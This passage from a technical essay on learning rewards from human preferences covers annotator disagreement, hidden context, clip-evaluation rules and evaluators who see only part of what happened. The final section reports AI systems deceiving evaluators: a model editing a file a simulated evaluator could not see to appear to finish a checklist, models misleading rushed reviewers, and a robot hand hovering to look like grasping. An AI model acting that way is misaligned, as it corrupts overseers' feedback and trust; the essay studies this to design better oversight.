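Disagreement rates give the same result. Two labels differ when their product is $-1$, which has probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$ for two different annotators and $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$ for one annotator asked twice. Lasting disagreement is therefore twice the gap between these rates. With 70% choosing A, two different annotators disagree $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time. If one annotator asked twice disagrees with themselves 32% of the time, then

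$$\tau = 2 \times (0.42 - 0.32) = 0.20.$$

The highest possible value at this split is 0.84, so lasting differences account for about a quarter of the variation in labels.

That figure fits different populations. Half the annotators might choose A 92% of the time and the other half 48%. Alternatively, about 24% of annotators might always give the same answer, which is A for 70% of them, while everyone else has a 70% chance of choosing A each time. A third answer from each person distinguishes these populations, because 7.2% of people in the first would choose B all three times, compared with 9.2% in the second. In general, $k$ answers per person identify the first $k$ moments of the distribution of leans.

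### What an abstain button adds

The second answers don't determine $\alpha$, which in this example could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Adding a third button for undecided annotators lets the learner observe $\alpha$ directly. If 25% press the button, 57.5% choose A and 17.5% choose B, then $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.575 - 0.175 = 0.4$. The button alone would leave $\tau$ anywhere between 0 and 0.59, so the learner needs both the button and the second answers to identify all three quantities. Asking people twice with the button present also shows whether the same people are undecided each time.

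The button becomes more important if undecided annotators don't split their clicks evenly between A and B. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the undecided 70% always click A because it is on the left. A then gets 70% of the labels although everyone with a preference prefers B. If the learner doesn't know how undecided annotators click, a 70% share for A is compatible with any $\mu$ from $-0.3$ to $0.7$. Randomising the position of the answers removes this bias, but not a habit of clicking the longer answer.

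Annotators who are paid per item may press an abstain button to save effort. If they do, $\alpha$ measures fatigue as well as indecision.

### Identified quantities can still be expensive to estimate

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough. Their learner sorts each query into one of three responses (average the labels, personalise, or ask for more information) by checking whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ exceed set thresholds. Suppose there are 100 queries, every true value is at least 0.1 from its threshold, and the learner accepts a 5% chance of making any mistake. The sufficient number of repeat pairs per query is

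$$\frac{32}{0.1^2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{6 \times 100}{0.05}\right) \approx 30{,}000.$$

For each query, the learner also needs about 120,000 anonymous labels and 1,900 labels collected with an abstain button. Across all 100 queries, it needs 3 million repeat pairs.

These numbers are larger than necessary. The proof requires each estimate to be within half the margin of the truth, although within the full margin would be enough, and this alone quadruples the sample sizes. If every query resembled the worked example, a normal approximation suggests that about 1,500 repeat pairs and the same number of anonymous labels would put $\tau$ on the correct side of its threshold. In the researchers' simulations, 512 anonymous labels per query plus at most 64 of every other kind were enough to choose the right response reliably, while anonymous labels alone did little better than chance.

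Even 1,500 pairs is far from normal practice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that standard pipelines treat one annotation per pair as sufficient. A developer with a small budget could spread repeats over many queries and estimate the average $\tau$. This would show how common lasting disagreement is in the data, but not which queries it affects.

### Annotators may remember their first answer

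The covariance argument assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. Suppose nobody has a lasting lean and everyone chooses A 70% of the time, so that two independent answers differ 42% of the time. If annotators remember and copy their first answer 24% of the time, they disagree with themselves only $0.76 \times 42\% = 32\%$ of the time. A learner that assumes independence would estimate $\tau = 0.20$, when the true value is zero.

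Varying the delay between an annotator's two answers can help show whether they are repeating the first from memory, because memory fades. If self-disagreement rises from 32% after an hour to 42% after a month, the differences between annotators that seemed lasting were temporary. The rise wouldn't prove that annotators repeated remembered answers, because a mood that lasts all afternoon also makes answers an hour apart agree, and people can change their minds within a month.

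*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would agree with themselves at the same rate. If participants remembered some of their earlier choices, fresh judgements would agree less often than 68%.

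Agreement was 73.9% when participants had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their reward models only on the clear preferences. The difference is in the expected direction, but with 46 comparisons in the first group and 29 in the second, it could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and would be wider if it accounted for the comparisons coming from only ten people.

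The 32% self-disagreement matches the worked example, but we can't calculate $\tau$ here. Participants judged answers to their own queries, so there is no second annotator to compare them with.

### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on the next page. On four trials per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. In 91% of the 200 switched trials, people didn't mention the switch in their written explanation. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they found similar rates in earlier experiments where they switched photographs of faces.

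Most annotators didn't object to a switch made seconds earlier, which gives some reason to think that people rarely copy a remembered answer days later. But this evidence is weak, because the page showed only one answer and annotators counted as noticing only if they wrote that it wasn't their choice. Some explanations described the original answer without mentioning the switch, which suggests that the writers remembered something. Wu also cites experiments in which people's false beliefs about which face they had chosen influenced their later choices. A first answer can therefore change the preference that the second is supposed to measure, even if the annotator doesn't remember giving it.

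The experiment switched annotators' choices after they had made them, which a normal annotation platform doesn't do, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels. Test-retest data are a better guide to how stable labels are. The experiment is stronger evidence against trying to learn someone's interpretation by asking for their reasons, because many participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

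An AI judge's repeated answers can also depend on each other, because the first answer may still be in the conversation. Wu falsely told fifteen models, in a calm tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this 1.5% of the time when it could see its earlier reasoning, and 51.7% of the time when it could see only its choice.

In a third experiment, Wu flipped training labels at random. In anonymous data, such errors look the same as weaker preferences. For example, if 75% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, 70% of the labels favour A. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the average score difference in a small reward model, while halving it in a larger one took about 33%. The damage barely showed in the usual accuracy test; flipping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

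### Lasting differences in values or in reading

Even perfectly independent repeats don't show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues note that $\tau$ may reflect stable values, but also stable differences in how annotators understand the task.

Suppose annotators are instructed to choose the "better" medical answer. In one population, everyone takes this to mean the answer they would want as a patient, but half want bluntness and half want reassurance. In another, everyone would want reassurance as a patient, but half take "better" to mean more medically complete, and the blunt answer is more complete. The corresponding halves of the two populations choose in exactly the same way, so the populations have the same $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and would still match if every annotator answered a thousand times.

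The developer can distinguish the two populations by asking a clearer question, such as which answer each annotator would personally want as a patient. The second population will agree and the first will remain split, provided everyone reads the new question the same way. A narrower question, such as which answer is more complete, wouldn't help, because both populations could agree about completeness.

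### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what mood they are in and which question they think they are answering. They prove that a learner that ignores hidden context and fits a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

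The result assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give every answer any score, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from the effect of the penalty. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they win.

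Borda count can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scholarship for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of users lose 1 point from the information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Borda count can also reward dishonest labels, because someone who wants A to win can help by ranking its closest rival below answers they like less.

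As with a single evaluator, the fitted ranking also depends on which comparisons the learner collects. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people, who value three answers at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second answer has the highest average. If the first two answers appear equally often, raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the first answer above the second in the Borda ranking, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

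In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case where the hidden context was the question each annotator was answering. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on both sets of labels, without marking which question each label answered, and another on only the harmlessness labels. The first model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, compared with 3.7% for the second.

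The proposed method learns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On the combined data, the answers explained 53% of the variance in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the method used one question at a time. Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best version. The method can therefore detect that something is missing without anyone recording what it is, which is useful when annotators read the same instructions differently. But a wide distribution doesn't identify the cause, because people who waver would also widen it.

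### Average reward from anonymous comparisons

A developer might prefer to rank answers by their average reward across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons. In their model, people always pick the answer they like more, so we can't tell from a label how strongly someone prefers it. Shirali and colleagues reach the same conclusion for people who don't always pick the answer they like more.

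Suppose two populations each choose A 70% of the time. In the first, everyone follows Bradley-Terry with a score difference of $+0.85$. In the second, 80% of people have a difference of $+1.95$ and choose A 87.5% of the time, while 20% have a difference of $-10$ and almost never choose it. The average difference in the second population is $-0.44$, so B has the higher average reward. We can't tell the two populations apart from anonymous labels, but we can by asking people twice, because a person gives different answers 42% of the time in the first population and 17.5% in the second.

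Shirali and colleagues pair each label with another from the same person, and use the pairs to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction is approximate, because two labels per person are enough to identify how much people vary but not the full distribution of their rewards.

Assumptions can also make the average recoverable. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers correctly if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's value, and small differences in that noise are possible. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because income changes the value of that information far more than the value of most other content. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, proposes a method based on which answer people prefer instead of how strongly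 they prefer it. The method provably recovers the direction of the population's average preference under conditions that the paper's summary calls "natural". Symmetry around the average would also make a population's majority choice informative, as it did for one evaluator.

### Choosing among three answers

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) want to recover the whole distribution of preferences, not just the average. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality, and that people differ in their weights $w$. They also assume infinitely many people, each of whom gives one label.

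Comparisons of two answers are not enough to identify how weights are distributed across a population. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has the opposite weights $-w$. The two halves' probabilities of choosing the first answer add up to 1, so every comparison splits 50–50, whatever $w$ is. A population divided over length therefore looks the same as one divided over formality, or one where nobody cares about either. More generally, these comparisons identify only how much more common each set of weights is than its opposite.

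That is still enough to identify the average weights if people compare nearly identical answers. When the feature difference $x$ is small, the share choosing A is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[w]\cdot x$. In the second population above, suppose the learner can create an answer one tenth of the way from B to A. Only 49.3% would choose it over B, which correctly indicates that the average favours B. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the learner now knows how rewards depend on features and can ask about answers between A and B. But it would need about 17,500 labels to distinguish 49.3% from an even split, and with answers this similar, small clicking habits could easily hide the difference.

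Asking people to choose their favourite of three answers reveals much more than asking them to compare two. Suppose half the annotators strongly want long summaries and half strongly want short ones, with weights of $+3$ and $-3$ on length. If they compare any two of a short, a medium and a long summary, they split 50–50. But when all three appear together, only about 5% choose the medium one, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

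Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics, which says that one such choice per person identifies the full distribution of weights. People don't have to rank the remaining two answers. Besides the linear rewards, the theorem assumes that each person chooses an answer with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward})$, and that:

- each choice includes at least three answers
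- the features of every answer vary over an open set that contains zero, so the data include small variations in every direction
- people's weights are independent of the features of the answers they see
- all moments of the distribution of weights are finite and don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition), which holds for normal and uniform distributions

The third condition fails if people write their own prompts, because the answers they see then depend on who they are. Without the exponential rule, a medium summary might be unpopular just because it is badly written in a way the known features don't describe.

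The researchers tested the theory with simulated users who each gave one label. The users were of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. For the opposed types, learning from three-way choices predicted preferences with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for two-way choices. For the third type, three-way choices did slightly worse, at 63.4% compared with 65.1%. Models trained with the true types and plenty of data reached 71% to 77%, so learning from one label per person did not achieve most of the possible improvement.

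Enough varied two-way comparisons would also recover each person's weights, but each person would have to answer at least as many different comparisons as there are weights. The learner would also need to know the probability of each choice, which one click doesn't reveal. A reward model with thousands of features would therefore require far more answers than any annotator could give.

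## An evaluator compares short clips of unfinished behaviour

Annotators usually see the whole of a chatbot answer, but evaluators who compare clips of a robot or a game often see behaviour that stops midway, and have to decide how much the rest matters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends just before the car crashes, and in the second the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the second car is damaged by the end of its clip, so an evaluator who counts damage picks the first clip, while one who judges the driving picks the second. Both evaluators see everything in the clips and may want the same thing from a car, but the learner receives only their choices.

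### Three questions the evaluator might be answering

In a clip, an agent starts in state $s_0$, takes actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and ends in state $s_T$. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the evaluator expects from state $s$ onwards. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return from $s$ under optimal behaviour, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then behaving optimally.

| Question | Score | Formula |
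|---|---|---|
| Which clip earned more? | Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Which clip shows better decisions? | Regret (lower is better) | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$ |
| Which clip leaves the agent better placed, counting what it has earned? | Bootstrapped return | $V(s_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ |

Some researchers use cumulative advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed. Any of these scores can go into the Bradley-Terry model, and most work on RLHF uses partial return. When a chatbot's whole answer is treated as a single step, the choice of score makes little difference.

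If every action has one certain outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel and regret becomes $V^*(s_0) - \big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\big]$. Regret and bootstrapped return then rank two clips from the same starting state identically if the evaluator's $V$ is correct. They can disagree when an action's outcome in the clip differs from what the evaluator expected. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a bad decision with a good outcome, so it has high regret and a high bootstrapped return.

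### The treasure grid

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an evaluator who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Clip A has a penalty of 1 and takes the robot to the left edge of a grid, while clip B has a penalty of 2 and doesn't take it there. An evaluator who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, but one who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right prefers A.

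In a simple example, the robot starts in cell 2 of a row of ten cells. The treasure in cell 10 is worth 20, and each step reduces the reward by 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right to cell 4. If the row has walls at its ends, cell 1 is nine steps from the treasure and worth $20 - 9 = 11$. If the row wraps around, cell 1 is one step away and worth $20 - 1 = 19$.

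| Score | Evaluator knows about the walls | Evaluator believes the row wraps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A: −1, B: −2, picks A | A: −1, B: −2, picks A |
| Regret | A: 2, B: 0, picks B | A: 0, B: 4, picks A |
| Bootstrapped return | A: 10, B: 12, picks B | A: 18, B: 14, picks A |

A choice of A could therefore come from someone who only counts costs, from someone with a false belief about the row, or from someone who likes to see the robot on the left. Repeating the comparison doesn't show which, because an evaluator who counts costs with $\beta = 1$ picks A 73% of the time, and so does one who uses bootstrapped return, believes the row wraps and has $\beta = 0.25$.

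Suppose the row has walls and the learner knows this, but the evaluator believes the row wraps around. What the learner infers depends on which question it thinks the evaluator is answering.

A learner that assumes partial return has to attribute every choice to rewards inside the clips. If the evaluator uses bootstrapped return and compares all the one-step clips, this learner infers a reward of 18 for entering cell 1, 19 for reaching the treasure and 14 for entering cell 5, up to a constant. It therefore treats a place that the evaluator thinks is useful as one that is good in itself.

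A learner that assumes regret also assumes the evaluator knows the best move from every cell. An evaluator who judges decisions and believes the row wraps will favour going left from cell 1. In a row with walls, that makes sense only if pushing against the wall is rewarded, so the learner infers a reward there. One reward function that fits the feedback perfectly gives 0 for every move the evaluator thinks best and penalises every other move by its regret. A robot trained on it would go left from cell 2 and then push against the wall forever.

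If a learner assumes that the evaluator compares clips by bootstrapped return, it estimates $V$ as well as $r$. When that assumption is correct, the learner can explain the evaluator's choices by assigning cell 1 a value of 19, and still learn that each step has a reward of $-1$ and the treasure is worth 20. The robot can then discard the evaluator's $V$, plan with its own correct map and go right.

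### What regret-based preferences identify

Knox and colleagues define identifiability by what the learned reward would make an agent do. Suppose an evaluator follows a given preference model and compares every possible pair of clips of some fixed length infinitely many times. The preference model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits the data has the same set of optimal policies as the true combination. This must hold for any clip length and any true reward function. The learned reward function can therefore differ from the true one.

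An agent can play safe and receive 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning $w$ or losing 10. Gambling is better if $w$ is above 10. An evaluator who always picks the clip with the higher partial return prefers a winning gamble to playing safe, and playing safe to a losing gamble. These preferences are the same for $w = 11$, where the agent should gamble, and for $w = 9$, where it shouldn't. An evaluator who judges by regret ignores how the gamble turned out. They prefer both gambling clips to the safe one at $w = 11$, even the losing one, and prefer the safe clip to both at $w = 9$.

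With Bradley-Terry noise, the learner could distinguish the two cases under partial return, because the evaluator would pick the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 trials when $w = 11$ and once in 8,100 when $w = 9$. But the learner would be relying on the exact frequency of rare mistakes.

Noise in the evaluator's choices doesn't help detect a constant added to every step's reward when the clips are equally long. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises both clips' partial returns by the same amount, so the evaluator's choices stay the same. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons where one clip reaches the goal early can distinguish the two reward functions, because that clip collects the extra 2 points fewer times. One-step clips also can't be used to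 identify the discount factor under partial return.

Regret avoids these problems because a clip has zero regret if all its moves are optimal and positive regret otherwise. If the evaluator compares all clips, the ones that never lose to another clip more than half the time are exactly the optimal ones. These clips show which moves are optimal in each state, and therefore which policies are optimal. Any reward function that reproduces the evaluator's preferences must make the same moves optimal. This argument depends only on how the evaluator ranks clips, so it also works for an evaluator who never makes mistakes.

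The proof assumes that the evaluator knows which moves are optimal, but the evaluator in the treasure grid does not. It also covers only the environment in the clips. If the evaluator knows about the walls, a reward of 0 for each step right and −2 for a step left from cell 2 fits their preferences in that environment. If someone later removed the walls so that the row wrapped around, a robot with that reward would still go right, even though the treasure would now be two steps to the left.

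### Testing the rules on people who know the reward

To find out which question people answer, Knox and colleagues first taught participants the reward function. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. After practising, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants for misunderstanding the task and 35 for preferring a clip where the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

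Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither rule described people well. The gap may be different for ordinary clips, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagreed.

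There is stronger evidence that people considered more than the reward earned in each clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This can't show whether they were judging decisions or prospects, because the two rules are nearly identical when each move has only one possible outcome, as the van's moves did.

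The assumed rule also affected how well the learner drove. With about 18 to 90 preferences, a learner that assumed regret produced near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return. With 181 or more, both always succeeded. But that data included a second batch, with some clips that ended early, which the researchers had collected specifically to help the partial-return learner. On the first batch alone, the partial-return learner drove worse than a van moving at random.

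### When goals can be separated from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs under two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function represents the evaluator's preferences between whole, endless futures, including gambles over them. They prefer the future with more expected reward in the long run.
- **Alignment.** The evaluator imagines one way in which events continue from each state, consisting of a policy and a set of rules for how the world responds. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole course of events that begins with that clip and continues as they imagine. In the imagined world, the starting state must have no effect on the share of time spent in each state in the long run.

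By the theorem, some pair $(r, V)$ then ranks all clips by bootstrapped return, and in every such pair, $r$ represents the evaluator's preferences between whole futures. This holds even if the imagined world is completely wrong. The learner recovers $r$ up to a positive multiplier and a constant per step, neither of which affects the ranking of endless futures.

In the proof, the evaluator compares clips that end in the same state, so $V(s_T)$ cancels and only the rewards matter. One-step clips show which steps are better. To find out how much better, the evaluator compares a long clip that repeats one step with a long clip that mixes the best and worst steps. If a step's reward is 60% of the way from worst to best, repeating it beats a mixture with 50% best steps and loses to one with 70%. This requires clips of unlimited length. The proof also allows any state to follow any other, so the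 evaluator may have to judge clips in which the robot teleports.

Short, realistic clips can be enough if the evaluator's choices follow Bradley-Terry, because choice frequencies then show how much the clips differ in the evaluator's judgement. Whether they are enough also depends on which clips are compared. In the row of ten cells, a step left from cell 2 always ends in cell 1, so one-step clips identify only the sum of that step's reward and the value of cell 1. A reward of -1 with a value of 19 fits the choices as well as a reward of 18 with a value of 0.

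Comparing two round trips from cell 2 can distinguish these explanations. In one clip the robot goes to cell 1 and back, and in the other it goes to cell 3 and back. Both trips incur a penalty of 2 and end in the same place, so an evaluator who only wants the treasure picks each half the time, whatever they believe about the walls. If the partial-return learner's rewards were correct, the evaluator would pick the trip to cell 1 in 88% of comparisons.

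Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the top-right corner of a five-by-five grid. Only one believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but when no pair of clips ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values of $V$ made learning slower, and using only pairs with a shared ending made it faster. The simulated evaluators followed the bootstrapped rule exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that people do.

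If the evaluator uses partial return instead, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return still recovers the right reward, because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere. If the evaluator judges by regret and has correct beliefs, the learner mistakes the negative of regret for the reward, which still gives the right policies in that environment. But if the evaluator judges by regret and falsely believes that the row wraps, the learner concludes that pushing against the left wall is good. Learners that assume partial return or regret make the same mistake.

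Another pair of clips would show which rule an evaluator with that false belief is using. In the first, the robot starts in cell 1 and pushes left against the wall twice without moving. In the second, it steps right and comes back. Both clips cost 2 and end in cell 1, so an evaluator who uses bootstrapped return picks each clip half the time. One who uses regret thinks pushing left was the right decision and picks the first clip 88% of the time. But someone who watches the robot hit a wall may stop believing that the row wraps. Marklund and Van Roy's model keeps beliefs fixed, and they suggest belief updates as an extension.

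Evaluators may also have beliefs about how competent the agent will be after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people a video of a simulated car either driving well or crashing into obstacles. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The 46 people who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than the 46 who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). Cliff's delta was 0.31, so a random person from the crash group would favour caution more than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

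A learner that assumes the evaluator judges clips by regret relative to perfect driving could misread this caution as a dislike of speed. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the caution to $V$ instead, because the alignment axiom lets the evaluator imagine any policy, including a bad driver's.

### Changing the evaluator to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's preferences fit a chosen model, rather than looking for one that already fit. They used the delivery task again and taught everyone the reward function. In one experiment, they showed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip, but didn't tell people to use that number. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating those numbers requires the reward function that the learner is trying to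 find.

In another experiment, they trained people to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (equivalent to regret here, because both clips in a pair started in the same place). Trainees practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them. The researchers then asked them which path scored higher on the measure they had learned. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people the same training but tested them on a new task with a spaceship and different rewards.

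The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of answers that each target rule predicted correctly when applied without noise.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (influenced / control) | Control | Influenced |
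|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train, same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
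| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the scores and training people on the same task had clear effects. Training for regret didn't carry over to the new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since the regret trainees found it harder to focus and to work out the score than people trained on partial return. The regret trainees also started from a higher baseline. Rewording the question worked only for partial return.

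In a version of the task with random teleportation, where regret and change in expected return can differ, neither reworded question significantly moved people towards its target. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage judgements about where the van ended up, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

The results of the small experiments are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the researchers treated hundreds of answers from nine or ten people as independent. They also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment. In the same-task training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

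Training people to follow the learner's rule didn't always improve the learned reward. People trained on partial return followed it much more closely, but a learner that assumed partial return still often failed to produce good driving from their answers. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few clips that reached the goal early. When they added 50 comparisons that included such clips, with simulated answers, the learner succeeded more often. Training had reduced the misspecification, but identifying the reward still required the right clips.

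These interventions give people an interpretation without revealing the one they had before. People trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret, so some were applying a rule they only partly accepted. A developer who trains annotators this way learns how to interpret their future answers but not their earlier ones.

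The control groups are better evidence of how people naturally interpret the task. In the same-task training experiment, regret predicted 68.8% of the control group's answers and partial return predicted 53.7%. The researchers could make this comparison because they had set the reward themselves. A developer could use a game with known rewards to learn which rule an annotator follows, but would then have to assume the annotator follows the same rule when judging real behaviour.

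Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people use their reward function without changing the function itself. Their experiments can't test whether training changes people's own values, because participants used rewards that the researchers gave them.

An evaluator taught to count only what happened in a clip doesn't need any beliefs about the future, so a false belief that the grid wraps can't affect their answers. An evaluator taught to calculate the biggest possible final score would still calculate it for a grid that wraps. But partial return can't always show whether a gamble was worth taking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers based on both partial return and regret, because partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

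## An evaluator sees only part of what happened

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. They approved, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that with access to the evaluators' beliefs, the learner could have made good use of this approval. If someone approves because they think the hand is holding the ball, their approval is evidence that holding the ball is good.

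These evaluators were wrong about what had already happened, unlike evaluators of unfinished clips, who can be wrong about what would happen next. People and programs that evaluate language models can make the same mistake. Lang and Forré cite experiments from 2024 that show this. In some, a model edited a file that a simulated evaluator couldn't see, so that the model seemed to have completed a checklist. In others, models misled people who had little time or expertise to check their answers and code.

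### The belief matrix

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who knows that they are missing something. Let $s$ be a complete course of events, let $o$ be what the evaluator sees of it, and let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability that they give to $s$ after seeing $o$. They score what they see by the return they expect:

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

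The evaluator then chooses between two observations by the Boltzmann rule, preferring $o$ to $o'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]\big)$. The belief matrix $B$ has a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible course of events. Each row sums to 1, but the beliefs don't have to be sensible.

Suppose an evaluator assigns a value of 2 if a hand holds the ball, and 0 if it hovers in front of the ball or clearly misses it. In one video the hand seems to hold the ball, and the evaluator is 90% sure that it does, so they score the video at $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$. With $\beta = 1$, they prefer this video to one of a clear miss 86% of the time.

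A standard learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it gives a return of 1.8 to holding and to hovering. If hovering is easier, the robot will learn to hover. This is misspecification, and a learner that knows $B$ can avoid it. With the return of a miss set to zero, that learner infers only that

$$0.9\,G(\text{hold}) + 0.1\,G(\text{hover}) = 1.8.$$

The true values of 2 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 18. A robot trained on the second pair would learn to hover in front of the ball. No number of further comparisons of these two videos would rule out 0 and 18.

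### What feedback reveals when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much a learner can infer if it knows $B$ and $\beta$ and has unlimited comparisons of everything the evaluator might see. Suppose two return functions, $G$ and $\tilde G$, imply the same choice probabilities. As with ordinary comparisons, $B\tilde G$ and $BG$ must then differ by the same constant $c$ for every observation. Each row of $B$ adds up to 1, so multiplying a constant by $B$ leaves it unchanged, and therefore

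$$B(\tilde G - G - c) = 0.$$

So any two return functions that fit the feedback differ by a constant plus some function that $B$ sends to zero. The steps also work in reverse, so adding any such difference to a return function that fits gives another that fits.

One restriction remains, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into its returns. The ambiguity is then

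$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

the set of return functions that come from some reward function and that $B$ sends to zero. If zero is its only member, feedback identifies $G$ up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. For the robot hand, the ambiguity consists of every multiple of $+1$ for holding and $-9$ for hovering.

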